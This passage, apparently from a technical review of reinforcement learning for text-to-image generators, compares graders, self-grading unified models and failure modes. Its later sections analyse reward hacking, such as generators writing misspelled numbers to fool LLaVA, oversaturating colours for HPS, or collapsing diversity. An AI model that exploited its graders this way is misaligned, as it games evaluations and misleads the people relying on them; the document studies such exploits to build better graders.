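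For 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar also switched between the two generators partway through denoising. When the trained generator did the first 8 of 40 steps and the starting one did the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, 30% remained. Since early steps settle the layout, this fits the idea that training changed how the generator arranges a scene. But both studies rely mainly on one public training run, and the gains might divide differently in a run with other prompts or a VLM as the grader.

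### Copying the grader

A generator that no longer copies images could still be learning its grader's preferences and errors. The aesthetic reward in the Berkeley experiments is an early example. The predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, and training the generator on its scores turned naturalistic animals into drawings. The blog post shows many as minimalist black-and-white line drawings. According to a footnote, the predictor was also "not exactly… correct" because of a problem involving number formats and the CLIP image encoder, so the generator was trained on a slightly flawed estimate of people's taste.

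Zhang and Liu found a case where the grader's meaning for a word replaced the generator's. For "a purple bear", the starting generator always drew a purple toy. Every image failed the check because the object detector has separate classes for bears and teddy bears. When they rescored the images with "teddy bear" as the correct class, all of them passed. The generator could follow the prompt under one reasonable meaning of "bear", but the detector's categories were based on a different one.

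The version trained with a KL penalty kept drawing toys. The version trained without it drew the animal that the detector counted as correct, in a single pale style. Its score on colour prompts rose from 89% to 93%, but part of that gain came from matching the detector's labels, which would make the results worse for a user who wanted a toy.

This objection applies much less to position prompts, because people also judged most of the trained generator's layouts correct. Here the grader's criterion matches the meaning of the prompt, so a generator that learns the criterion also learns the task.

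### Learning to edit without examples

Image editing is a cleaner test, because the usual training data consists of examples of the task. Each example has a picture, an instruction such as "make the car red", and the edited picture. Such examples are scarce, and developers often generate them with older models, whose faults the new model learns.

Kumari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs*, trained an editor called NP-Edit without edited pictures. They started with a 2-billion-parameter text-to-image generator and gave it the original picture as an extra input. For each result, a VLM answered yes or no to whether the edit had happened and whether everything else had stayed the same. As in *Dual-Process Image Generation*, training raised the probability of the right answers by passing gradients through the VLM into the generator. The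 standard came from a grader instead of target images, although this was not reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

A second loss kept the results close to what the original generator would produce from a caption of the edited picture. The following scores are out of 10 on GEdit-Bench, a set of real users' editing requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training signal | Overall score |
|---|---|
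| VLM questions only | 1.93 |
| Match with the original generator only | 4.93 |
| Both, without the question about unchanged content | 5.76 |
| Both | 6.10 |

Training on the VLM questions alone produced unrealistic pictures and eventually diverged. The original generator and the captions alone accounted for most of the performance, while the grader helped most with tasks such as removing an object and with keeping the rest of the picture intact. The full method matched Qwen-Image-Edit, a model ten times as large, when both used four denoising steps (6.10 to 6.06), but Qwen-Image-Edit scored 7.36 with its normal 50 steps.

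NP-Edit still learned from a great deal of data. About 3 million reference images supplied the scenes for ordinary edits, and another VLM wrote the instructions and the captions of the desired results. Using only 1% of the images lowered the score to 4.66. The original generator had already learned from captioned images what a red car looks like. The method had no examples of how a particular picture should change, which weakened its edits. Kumari and colleagues report that edits may alter fine details or not fully preserve a person's or object's identity.

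Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?*, also did without a grader made for editing. Their method, Lever-Edit, uses a VLM to turn the original picture and the instruction into a description of the finished image. Graders built for text-to-image generation, including HPSv3, then score the edited picture against that description. The description can include a brown dog that should remain on the sofa, but it can't specify every hair, so this reward checks only roughly whether the edit preserved the original.

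The starting model, FLUX.1-Kontext, could already edit images. Training raised its HPSv3 score from 5.3 to 15.0, but its overall GEdit-Bench score rose only from 5.763 to 5.788. Its score on a separate learned measure of whether the edit had been carried out rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Giving the graders the raw instruction resulted in a score of 0.73 on that measure. The generator learned a good deal about what HPSv3 scores highly but rather little about editing. The method also used captions from a model such as GPT or Gemini to keep its descriptions accurate.

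### Learning to paint with code

The designer Surya Narreddi and two collaborators moved further from ordinary image training by using a language model that paints by writing programs (Narreddi, 2026, *Training AI to Paint with Code*). A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters received a request, such as a peach hibiscus in watercolour, and wrote JavaScript for p5.brush, a library that imitates paint. A browser ran the program, and graders scored the picture.

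The first reward combined nine signals, including five from learned judges of qualities such as technique and depth. It levelled off at about 0.65 while every picture remained a flat flower with five rounded petals. The five judges' scores turned out to be almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.95. Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated paintings by hand and built a pool of references from them. A judge compared each new painting with two references, and the share of comparisons it won became the largest part of the reward:

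r = 0.60 · (share of wins) + 0.30 · HPSv3 + 0.05 · (program works) + 0.05 · (length is acceptable)

The new run passed 0.65 and kept rising. The two numbers measure different things, so this alone doesn't show better painting, but the programs also shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000.

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) reproduces the project openly, which makes the source of each contribution easier to trace. Its pool has 178 paintings by four other language models, which worked from real photographs of hibiscus flowers and revised their programs after a VLM's comments. One person chose the paintings and sorted them into two grades. The model in training received the text of the request and, after each attempt, one number, but never a picture, a reference program or a comment.

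When HPSv3 alone scored quality, about three quarters of the improvement came from bad paintings becoming rare. The median painting's reward rose by 0.155 and the best painting's by only 0.034. When the reward also included comparisons with the pool, the good paintings improved too, and the share of the canvas covered in paint doubled. Those runs lasted 110 steps instead of 60, so the results are only roughly comparable, but the model won more comparisons with the pool as training continued.

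In one sense this is copying. The article predicts that "the model will learn to imitate what the pool contains", and within each run the paintings became more alike. But the model couldn't copy any brushstroke, because it had no access to the references. It could only try programs and learn which ones won. Its ability to write those programs came from earlier training on text and code, and p5.brush supplied the bleeding edges and paper texture. The instructions asked for 15 to 30 painted shapes, but the model used 7 to 9 on average because the number of shapes had almost no effect on the reward.

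### The standard and the skill

The claim that a grader teaches the task conflates the standard for good images with the skills needed to produce them. A reward can teach a standard even when the generator has no examples of it. Rewards have done this for file size, and for watercolours using one person's ratings of 178 pictures. In the Hugging Face project, changing only the weights of the two judges produced three different styles from the same model and pool.

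The skills come mostly from earlier training, and what reinforcement adds depends on practice. Zhang and Liu tested this by leaving 20 kinds of object out of the training prompts. The rule for "left of" is the same for every object, so a generator that had learned the whole rule should have applied it at once to objects it had not practised. During the first 26,000 images, training helped about as much as one extra attempt per prompt, and hardly any previously unsolved prompts became solvable. After 44,000 to 78,000 images of position prompts, the generator began to solve some of the previously unsolved ones, first with objects from the training prompts and then, more slowly, with the objects left out.

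The full Flow-GRPO training carried over further. Of Bhatnagar's 398 prompts, 140 used everyday objects that GenEval's detector can't recognize, such as crowns and sunflowers. Neither the reward nor the training prompts covered these objects. The starting generator got 67.1% of these prompts right in one attempt and the trained one 92.8%, according to two automatic judges not used in training. The generator had already learned what the objects looked like from captioned images, and reinforcement made it better at matching the position, number and colour that the prompt asked for.

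## Can a model grade its own images?

A unified multimodal model such as BAGEL can supply its own reward by using its image understanding to score the images it generates. Developers then don't have to collect preference labels or run a second large model.

Self-grading is the hardest case for the idea of ground truth, because no second model supplies facts that the first one lacks. It can transfer information from the model's image understanding to its image generation, but only the prompts can add new information.

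A model's reward for its own images helps only if the part that reads images catches mistakes that the part that generates them makes. This happens often, partly because checking a picture tends to be easier than making one. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the mismatch "conduction aphasia", after a disorder in which people understand speech but struggle to repeat it.

### BAGEL as its own grader

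In *Read It Back*, Huang and colleagues call the reward Self-SpectraReward when the generator's own reading side computes the prompt likelihood. Training with this reward brought BAGEL to 89.5 on GenEval, compared with 88.3 with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the best external grader overall, and 86.8 with the 235-billion-parameter grader. GenEval's object detector played no part in the reward, so the result reflects more than increased agreement between BAGEL's reading and generating sides.

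Self-grading's lead over external graders is small and depends on the benchmark. BAGEL's own reward gave a better result than Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on GenEval 2 (33.9 vs. 31.8) but slightly worse results on DPG-Bench (87.7 vs. 88.1) and both versions of TIIF-Bench.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on OmniGen2, another unified model. OmniGen2's mean score over four benchmarks rose from 79.70 to 83.72 with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the grader, and to 84.85 with its own reading side, which has only 3 billion parameters. About three quarters of the difference between the two graders comes from one benchmark, the long TIIF-Bench prompts, where OmniGen2 scored 81.3 with its own reading side as the grader and 77.9 with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

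On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of the world, training raised BAGEL's score from 0.70 to 0.76 when the model wrote out its reasoning before drawing. Without that step, the score barely changed, going from 0.53 to 0.52. BAGEL could already state many of the relevant facts, and self-grading apparently made it better at drawing what it had written.

### Does a grader work better on images from its own model?

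Huang and colleagues argue that the reward from BAGEL's image-reading side is better calibrated to the differences that occur between BAGEL's images because that side shares a tokenizer, a vision encoder and pretraining data with the side that generates them. A larger VLM may understand pictures better in general but still rank BAGEL's images less well.

Their appendix complicates the argument about a shared encoder. BAGEL normally reads images through one encoder and generates them through another, but it can also use features from both when reading. Self-SpectraReward scored 89.5 on GenEval with both sets of features and 87.8 without the generator's, the same score as with Qwen3-VL-8B as the grader. BAGEL's lead on GenEval therefore depends on features from its generating side, as the hypothesis would predict. But these features may contain fine visual detail that would help any grader,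 and leaving them out slightly improved the score on long TIIF-Bench prompts.

A better test would take two unified models that read about equally well and have each one grade both its own images and the other's. If matching matters, each generator should improve more with its own reading side. If one reading side is just the better grader, both generators should improve more with that one. Huang and colleagues used BAGEL's reading side only on BAGEL's images, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Researchers could also test this without any training, by having people rank groups of images from each generator and checking whether each reading side agrees with those rankings more often on images from its own model.

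### The gap between reading and generating

If self-grading works by moving information across, it should help most when a model reads much better than it generates. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, tested this with a reward called GvU. For a prompt of n tokens it is the geometric mean of their probabilities,

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n) = eʳ

where r is the average log-probability that Self-SpectraReward uses. The two rewards put the images in a group in the same order and differ only in the spacing. Pan and colleagues describe theirs as a token-level reward, but the formula combines the tokens into one number per image.

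Training raised the regular version of X-Omni, a unified model, from 0.68 to 0.81 on GenEval. The weaker version, which read images slightly better but generated them much worse, rose from 0.21 to about 0.50. The larger gain fits the idea, although a generator that starts at 0.21 has more room to improve under any reward.

A weak reading side may not help at all. SUDER, an earlier method, also uses likelihood rewards but trains both sides of the model. Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026) applied it to Janus-Pro-1B, a small unified model, in *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*, and the GenEval score went from 74.4 to 74.3. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, *Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 80 without SUDER and 84 with it. Those figures come from different papers, so model size is only one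 possible reason for the difference.

Training a model on images it has graded itself can also damage its ability to understand images, a risk that a separate grader avoids. In UniCorn, Han and colleagues' method, BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts, makes eight images for each, and rates them from 0 to 10 against written criteria, giving its reasoning first. It then trains on its best-rated images. Training on these images alone slightly improved generation on short TIIF-Bench prompts (71.0 to 72.3), but BAGEL's score on a test of visual perception fell from 1,685 to 311, which would leave it hardly able to grade another round.

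UniCorn prevented the collapse by also using the same material to train BAGEL to recover the prompt from a good image, predict an image's rating, and turn a poor image into a better one. The perception score stayed at 1,660, and GenEval rose from 78 to 82. BAGEL's GenEval score had fallen when Huang and colleagues used overall ratings as a reward. UniCorn's ratings may work better because of the criteria and the written reasoning, or because they are used only to select images, so a small difference between two ratings doesn't become a large advantage.

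The untrained BAGEL scores 78, 82 and 84 on GenEval in three of these papers, so the methods' final scores can't be ranked against each other.

### Rewards for agreement

All the methods above start from text, but Thawkar and colleagues start from 10,000 uncaptioned real photographs. They split a unified model into three roles: a Proposer that writes questions about a photograph, a Solver that answers them, and a Generator that makes images. Each role is a small set of added weights on the same frozen network.

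The Solver receives each question in seven wordings and earns reward for answers that match its most common one. Sometimes all seven answers agree even though the Solver gave other answers nearly the same probability each time. Thawkar and colleagues therefore also measure uncertainty by how evenly the Solver spreads its probability over the possible next words, and they reward the Proposer for questions where that uncertainty is high.

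Training the Generator starts with a photograph. The Solver describes it, the Generator draws a new picture from the description, and the Solver answers the same questions about both pictures. The reward is higher when more answers match, and it also includes a term that compares the description with the new picture and with a caption of that picture. This training raised GenEval scores by three points on each of three unified models that generate images in quite different ways. On BLIP3o, one of the three, the score rose from 84 to 87, but only to 85 when training used the model's own images instead of photographs. It stayed at 84 when the reward left out the comparison of answers.

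Zhou and colleagues' method, MATE, trains the reading and generating sides of Janus-Pro-1B on difficult examples that each produces for the other. The reading side writes four descriptions of an image, and the generating side produces eight images from each suitable one. The generating side then trains on the description whose images score worst on average. The reading side, in turn, trains on the generated images it describes worst. The selected outputs are the starting material for the next round.

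A description can be hard to draw because it is wrong, so MATE first discards descriptions that don't fit their image. UnifiedReward, a separate VLM trained on preferences, scores both this fit and the drawings, so the model generates its own exercises but doesn't grade them. MATE raised GenEval from 74.4 to 76.8 and the mean of GenEval and DPG-Bench from 78.3 to 80.3. The mean still reached 79.5 when Zhou and colleagues used fixed starting material and selected the descriptions and images the model handled best. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on difficulty, though each figure comes from a single run. Using two unrelated models for the two roles gave the generator a similar gain of 2.1 points, so the roles don't need to share a network.

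### Confidence without a reading side

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, don't use a reading side at all. Their method, SOLACE, mixes a finished image with fresh noise ε at several noise levels t, as in flow-matching training, and asks the generator to predict that noise. The reward is

R = average over t of −log(mean of ‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

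Here ε̂ is the prediction, and the mean is over eight noise samples. A small error gives a high reward. Kim and Cho argue that a generator trained on many captioned pictures should make smaller errors on images that look real and match the prompt.

Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium supported the argument fairly well. The model's scores for composition, lettering and matching the prompt came close to those of the large version, which has more than three times as many parameters. Scores that predict people's preferences improved only modestly.

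But noise is also easy to predict when the image is empty. When Kim and Cho trained on all the denoising steps, the generator began to produce blank or textureless images. They avoided this by training only on the last 60% of the steps. A subtler weakness remains, because the reward reflects what the generator tends to predict for a prompt. A generator that usually draws four cups for "three red cups" may well be more confident about four than about three.

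### When both sides share a mistake

Self-grading rewards consistency between the prompt given to the generating side and the reading side's answer about the image. An image is correct only if it shows what the prompt's words refer to. When both sides have learned the same mistake, an image can be consistent but incorrect.

Suppose many captions in a model's training data mislabeled oboes as bassoons. Both are woodwinds, but a bassoon is much taller and has a thin, curved metal tube leading to the mouthpiece. For the prompt "a bassoon on a chair", the generating side draws an oboe 80% of the time and a bassoon 20% of the time. The reading side gives the word "bassoon" a probability of 0.6 when the image shows an oboe and 0.2 when it shows a bassoon. Each of the other four words has the same probability for both images.

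With prompt likelihood as the reward, the oboe's advantage in average log-probability is

(log 0.6 − log 0.2) / 5 = (log 3) / 5 ≈ 0.22

With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of an oboe by exp(0.22/0.1), or about 9. The odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, so 97% of the images show the wrong instrument. Yet every internal measure has improved. The reward is higher, the reading side detects "bassoon" in the pictures more often, and a description of each picture is more likely to lead back to the prompt.

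Now suppose a separately trained VLM gives the label "bassoon" a probability of 0.05 for an image of an oboe and 0.6 for an image of a bassoon. Under the same penalty, the odds of an oboe fall from 4:1 to 1:36, and 97% of the images show a real bassoon. The generator and the algorithm are the same in both cases. The outside grader helps only because it didn't learn the same mistake. How often different models' mistakes overlap has to be measured.

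Asking the same model several times doesn't solve the problem either. If a Solver answers a question with two possible answers seven times independently, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each answer has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time. Training towards the majority therefore helps on questions the Solver usually gets right but reinforces its errors on those it usually gets wrong. Comparing its answers about photographs and generated pictures can also miss errors, because the answers match if the Solver counts four cups as three in both.

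Han and colleagues' own experiments show that greater self-consistency doesn't always mean better images. They measured consistency with a test called UniCycle, in which a model draws a picture and then answers questions about it. A language model that doesn't see the picture compares the answers with the prompt and with reference answers. UniCorn, a version of BAGEL trained on its own judgments, answered every question correctly for 46.5% of prompts, against 36.6% for BAGEL before this training and 40.0% for a second version trained on data that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen VLM had helped construct. On ordinary image benchmarks, however, the second version scored slightly higher than UniCorn on TIIF-Bench (74.4 to 73.8), higher on a broad test called OneIG (44.9 to 42.6) and slightly lower on WISE (54 to 55).

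### Bringing in a stronger critic

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between a related critic and an outside one. Its generator, Qwen-Image-2512, encodes prompts with a Qwen-VL model. A fixed Qwen-VL model also acts as the critic, so this is self-critique in a loose sense.

The critic describes what is wrong with an image and writes a revised prompt that includes the correction. If the prompt asked for two red cups and the image has three, the critic revises the prompt to emphasize that there must be exactly two. A slowly updated copy of the generator receives the revised prompt, while the generator receives the original. The generator is trained to match the copy's prediction at each denoising step. This method doesn't turn the critique into a reward or use a corrected image as a target.

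Wu and colleagues also tried verifying the revised prompts. The generator draws a new image from the revised prompt and the same starting noise, and training uses that prompt only if the critic accepts the image.

| Critic | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.747 | 32.58 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.808 | 32.37 | 0.761 |
| Qwen-VL, with verification | 0.818 | 35.07 | 0.790 |
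| GPT-5.6-Luna, an external model | 0.882 | 35.53 | 0.775 |

On GenEval, the stronger external critic more than doubled the gain, which suggests that the Qwen critic's ability had limited the generator's improvement. On GenEval 2 the external critic and the verified Qwen critic performed similarly, and on text rendering the verified Qwen critic was better. Without verification, Qwen's advice slightly worsened the lettering. A critic can spot a misspelled word and still suggest a prompt that doesn't fix it. Verification removes much of the advice that doesn't work, but it can't remove advice based on a mistake that the critic makes both times.

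The gains came from prompts the starting model had handled badly. On prompts it had handled well, scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100. The critic skips images it rates as satisfactory, so the training data contains nothing to preserve performance on those prompts.

### What still comes from outside

Published self-grading loops all draw on something outside the model, though the papers often describe them as closed or free of external supervision.

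| Method | Prompts or images from outside | Other outside help during training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-SpectraReward | An existing set of training prompts | None for the reward |
| GvU | 50,000 prompts about positions, numbers and details | None for the reward |
| UniCorn | None, since BAGEL writes the prompts | Ten prompt categories and rating criteria from the developers |
| Ask, Solve, Generate | 10,000 photographs | Fixed models that measure similarity |
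| MATE | 5,000 texts and 5,000 images, with the pairing ignored | UnifiedReward for scores and SigLIP, an image-text model, for similarity |
| SOLACE | Prompts from a text-rendering task | None for the reward |
| UniEvo-VL | Prompts for each of the three tasks | A fixed Qwen-VL critic, or GPT-5.6-Luna |

Unlabelled photographs would not correct the mistake about the bassoon. The model could learn from them what both instruments look like, but not which one people call a bassoon, and the captions it wrote for them would mix up the two names.

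A descriptive prompt could help correct a model's mistake about what a name refers to. If someone asks for "a bassoon, a tall wooden instrument with a thin curved metal tube", a picture of an oboe makes the words "tall" and "curved metal tube" less probable. If the model's reading side understands these words, they can outweigh its mistake about the name. The correction then comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

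Developers also add outside information when they use benchmark results to choose settings. Huang and colleagues included the generator's features in BAGEL's reward because this improved the average result, and they left out the end-of-text marker partly because this raised the GenEval score from 88.5 to 89.5. GenEval's detector was trained on labelled objects, so these choices draw on labels that BAGEL didn't produce.

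## How do generators exploit their graders?

In 2023, Black and colleagues also trained their generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, again basing the reward on LLaVA's descriptions. The generator began to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA interpreted the writing as the requested number, so the image earned a high reward.

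Researchers call this a typographic attack. A person usually designs such an attack, but here nobody did, and the generator received only one score per image from LLaVA. A few early images probably contained marks that looked a little like letters, since pictures from the web often include lettering. If LLaVA's descriptions of those images mentioned the right number slightly more often, the images earned above-average rewards and the update made such marks more probable. Later batches then contained more of them, some easier to read, and training reinforced the more readable ones in turn. Black and colleagues didn't trace this process, but it is enough for the algorithm to find the flaw.

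The flaw is in the grader, because the update raised the reward as intended. If LLaVA had counted the turtles, the same update would have favoured images with six. The mistake is understandable, since a sign or label in a photograph usually indicates what the photograph shows, but this stops being true once a generator gains reward by adding the label.

On their project page, Black and colleagues report that training with every reward they tried eventually destroyed the content of the images. When they rewarded large files, the images ended as pure noise. The reward measured file size correctly, since noise does make large files, but people want more from a picture than a large file. The researchers looked at the images and chose the last version of the generator before it deteriorated.

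### One generator, four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) trained the same generator on different rewards and compared what went wrong. The generator was Janus-Pro-1B, the small unified model from the self-grading experiments, and it was trained for about 3,000 steps. One reward was HPS, a preference reward model built on CLIP. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects. A third, ORM, came from a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The last combined HPS with the detector.

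| Reward | Measures that rose | Measures that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and a separate aesthetic score | Correct objects, match with the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colour |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| ORM | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the object |
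| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more steadily and moderately | No clear fall reported | Still oversaturated |

When HPS was the only reward, the measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Hong and colleagues also tracked PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, and none of these rose consistently under any of the rewards.

A fall in another learned score doesn't prove that the images got worse. HPS favours striking colour, so it may give a low score to a plain picture that matches the prompt exactly. The images themselves are better evidence, and under all four rewards Hong and colleagues found tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

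A generator can improve even while it exploits its grader, and a weak generator has more room to improve. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Training Janus-Pro-1B on any of the four rewards raised all three scores, and its combined score rose from 0.28 to between 0.33 and 0.38. The larger Janus-Pro-7B started with a combined score of 0.47. Training it on HPS raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42.

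*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast between two much stronger generators. Its preference reward model learned from about five million votes on a public website. After training on that reward alone, the best version of FLUX.2-dev won 51% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ideogram 4, which people rated more highly before this training, won only 27%, even with an extra reward for correct lettering. The two generators differ in many other ways, so strength may not fully explain the contrast.

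### Can graders detect malformed objects?

To find out why every reward led to malformed objects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one clean and the other visibly defective. A grader got one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Grader | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
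|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did about as well as chance, and the aesthetic score was higher for the malformed image more often than for the clean one. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in about seven out of ten pairs. UnifiedReward also tied often, but it was right in 86 of the 110 pairs where its scores differed.

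A grader that scores a malformed image above a clean one does more harm in training than a grader that scores them equally, because it teaches the generator to produce the defect. For one pair of images for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290, and ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0. The detector gave both 0.9.

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' remedy. Its reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They used about 200 labelled images to improve the question, without retraining the VLM. A language model examined the images that the VLM misjudged with the current question and proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that best separated clean images from malformed ones. One of the resulting questions mentions irregular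 lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

Adding ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards changed Janus-Pro-1B's WISE scores as follows.

| Original reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.38 |
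| ORM | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.40 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.40 |

Realism rose in every case. Aesthetics fell only where HPS was part of the reward, except for a slight drop for Janus-Pro-7B with ORM, from 0.60 to 0.58. This pattern suggests that GPT-4o, like HPS, had been scoring images with vivid colours higher, so some of the loss in aesthetics may be the exploit disappearing.

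A separate benchmark, EvalAlign, measures how faithful images are to reality. Janus-Pro-1B scored 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 after training on the original rewards, so those rewards barely improved structure. With ArtifactReward, it scored between 0.88 and 0.93. But EvalAlign also uses a VLM as its judge. ArtifactReward also misranked 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator could learn to exploit those errors too.

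### Where do exploitable errors come from?

Many exploits use a feature that usually accompanies good images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to compression. When a grader must reduce many criteria to one number, it tends to rely on a few features that are simple to measure, and a generator can often produce those features more easily than real quality.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a FLUX.2-dev version that they had trained on the preference reward together with checklists for the prompt, and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing, for instance on a napkin, and it replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism. When one prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, the original model drew one, but the trained version produced something closer to a photograph. Perhaps people vote for the more photographic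 image in most pairs, so the grader learned to favour it even where the prompt rules it out. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a similar result with HPSv3, where training led to attractive images centred on people that broke the prompt's requirements.

Rewards for following the prompt have a similar problem, because they favour images whose content is easy to recognise. Ban and colleagues also prompted for children's toys visible only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preferences and a checklist of requested content added a solid wooden horse on the table. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on the checklist alone, it won only 37% of comparisons with the version without this training. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports simplified compositions and missing backgrounds after training on the GenEval check alone, and notes that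 such shortcuts can appear very early.

Whether a missing background counts as reward hacking depends on whether the image only has to match its prompt. The prompt "a photo of a cow" doesn't mention a background, so a cow on a blank field satisfies it. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) takes this more lenient view of its own GenEval training. A separate CLIP score also rose, which suggests that the images did match their prompts better. PickScore fell modestly late in training, which the paper attributes to the detector favouring simple, unambiguous images.

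Malformed objects arise differently, as side effects of other changes. An extra limb often doesn't increase the reward, but the reward can't discourage it if the grader doesn't detect it. The same weights draw limbs, colours and backgrounds, so an update that makes the colours more vivid can also distort a hand. The distortion remains because the colours raise the reward and the grader doesn't penalise the hand.

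A grader can also give a meaningless score to an image unlike anything in its training data. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes GARDO, a method based on the observation that hacking often occurs where the grader is most uncertain. The turtle images with misspelled labels may be an example of this problem as well as of misleading features, because web photographs often contain labels but rarely ones like "ttutttas".

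Ba and colleagues suggest why training reaches such images. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of rewards differed from prompt to prompt. For a simple prompt, the highest reward a normal image can get may be low. The usual loss has no stopping point for each prompt, so training keeps pushing for higher rewards even when only abnormal images can get them. They also argue that graders that predict people's choices poorly, such as CLIP, are easier to exploit. But accuracy on ordinary pairs is an incomplete guide, because it doesn't measure how a grader scores the odd images that training produces.

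Finally, a grader may reward sampling noise as if it were fine texture, which teaches the generator to produce more of it. Some of the noise that Flow-GRPO adds during training can remain in the finished image. The survey lists CPS, a redesigned sampler that keeps noise and signal in fixed proportions, as a way to reduce this exploitation, and *DiverseGRPO* (2025) credits the same sampler with more accurate rewards. This evidence is indirect, since a cleaner image could improve training for other reasons.

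*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes the problem to giving every denoising step the same reward, which it says leads to repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns. Assigning credit to the right steps might well reduce these side effects, but it wouldn't have helped with the turtles, because LLaVA would have scored the finished picture just as highly.

### Does access to the gradient make exploitation worse?

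Simple arithmetic supports an earlier hypothesis, which Hong and colleagues mention, that methods passing gradients through the grader are more open to reward hacking than methods using only its score.

A 512 × 512 image contains 786,432 colour values. Suppose a small change to any one of them moves the score by the same amount, up for some values and down for others. If every value changes in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 887 (√786,432) times the effect of one change. If every change follows the gradient, all 786,432 effects add up, and the score moves about 887 times as far as it typically does with random changes of the same size. A pattern too faint for people to notice could therefore change the score a lot. In practice, the generator can't set each pixel independently, which limits the patterns it can learn.

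*ReDiF* describes the difference in similar terms. A gradient method follows the grader's gradient exactly in every sample, including in directions that raise the score without improving the image. A score-only method never computes that gradient. It moves in the same direction on average if both methods use the same random sampling process, but sampling noise smooths its path and a limit on each update slows it. A score-only method should therefore have difficulty finding an exploit that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels. Writing a number in the image is a much easier exploit to find because it still works when the letters are crooked.

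The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that when the original reward isn't differentiable, developers who use gradient methods have to train a differentiable approximation, even if they already have accurate feedback. The generator can then exploit errors that the approximation introduces.

Direct comparisons are harder to interpret. *ReDiF* compares the two approaches with the same reward, starting model and budget, but its gradient version also removes the random noise from sampling and passes gradients through only some of the steps, so those changes could explain any difference in the results. Score-only training also leads to exploits, including the turtles, the saturated colours of Janus-Pro and the photographic storybook, but gradient methods probably lead to more kinds of exploit, and sooner.

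### Loss of diversity

A generator can also earn more reward by producing the same kind of image every time. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) explains this with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies an image's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the image's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty.

Suppose the generator draws a prompt as a photograph half the time and as a watercolour the other half. Both are correct, but the grader scores photographs 0.85 and watercolours 0.80. With penalty weight β, the optimum multiplies the odds of a photograph by exp(0.05/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is 1.65, and 62% of the images are photographs. At β = 0.01, the factor is 148, and 99.3% of the images are photographs. With no penalty, all of them are.

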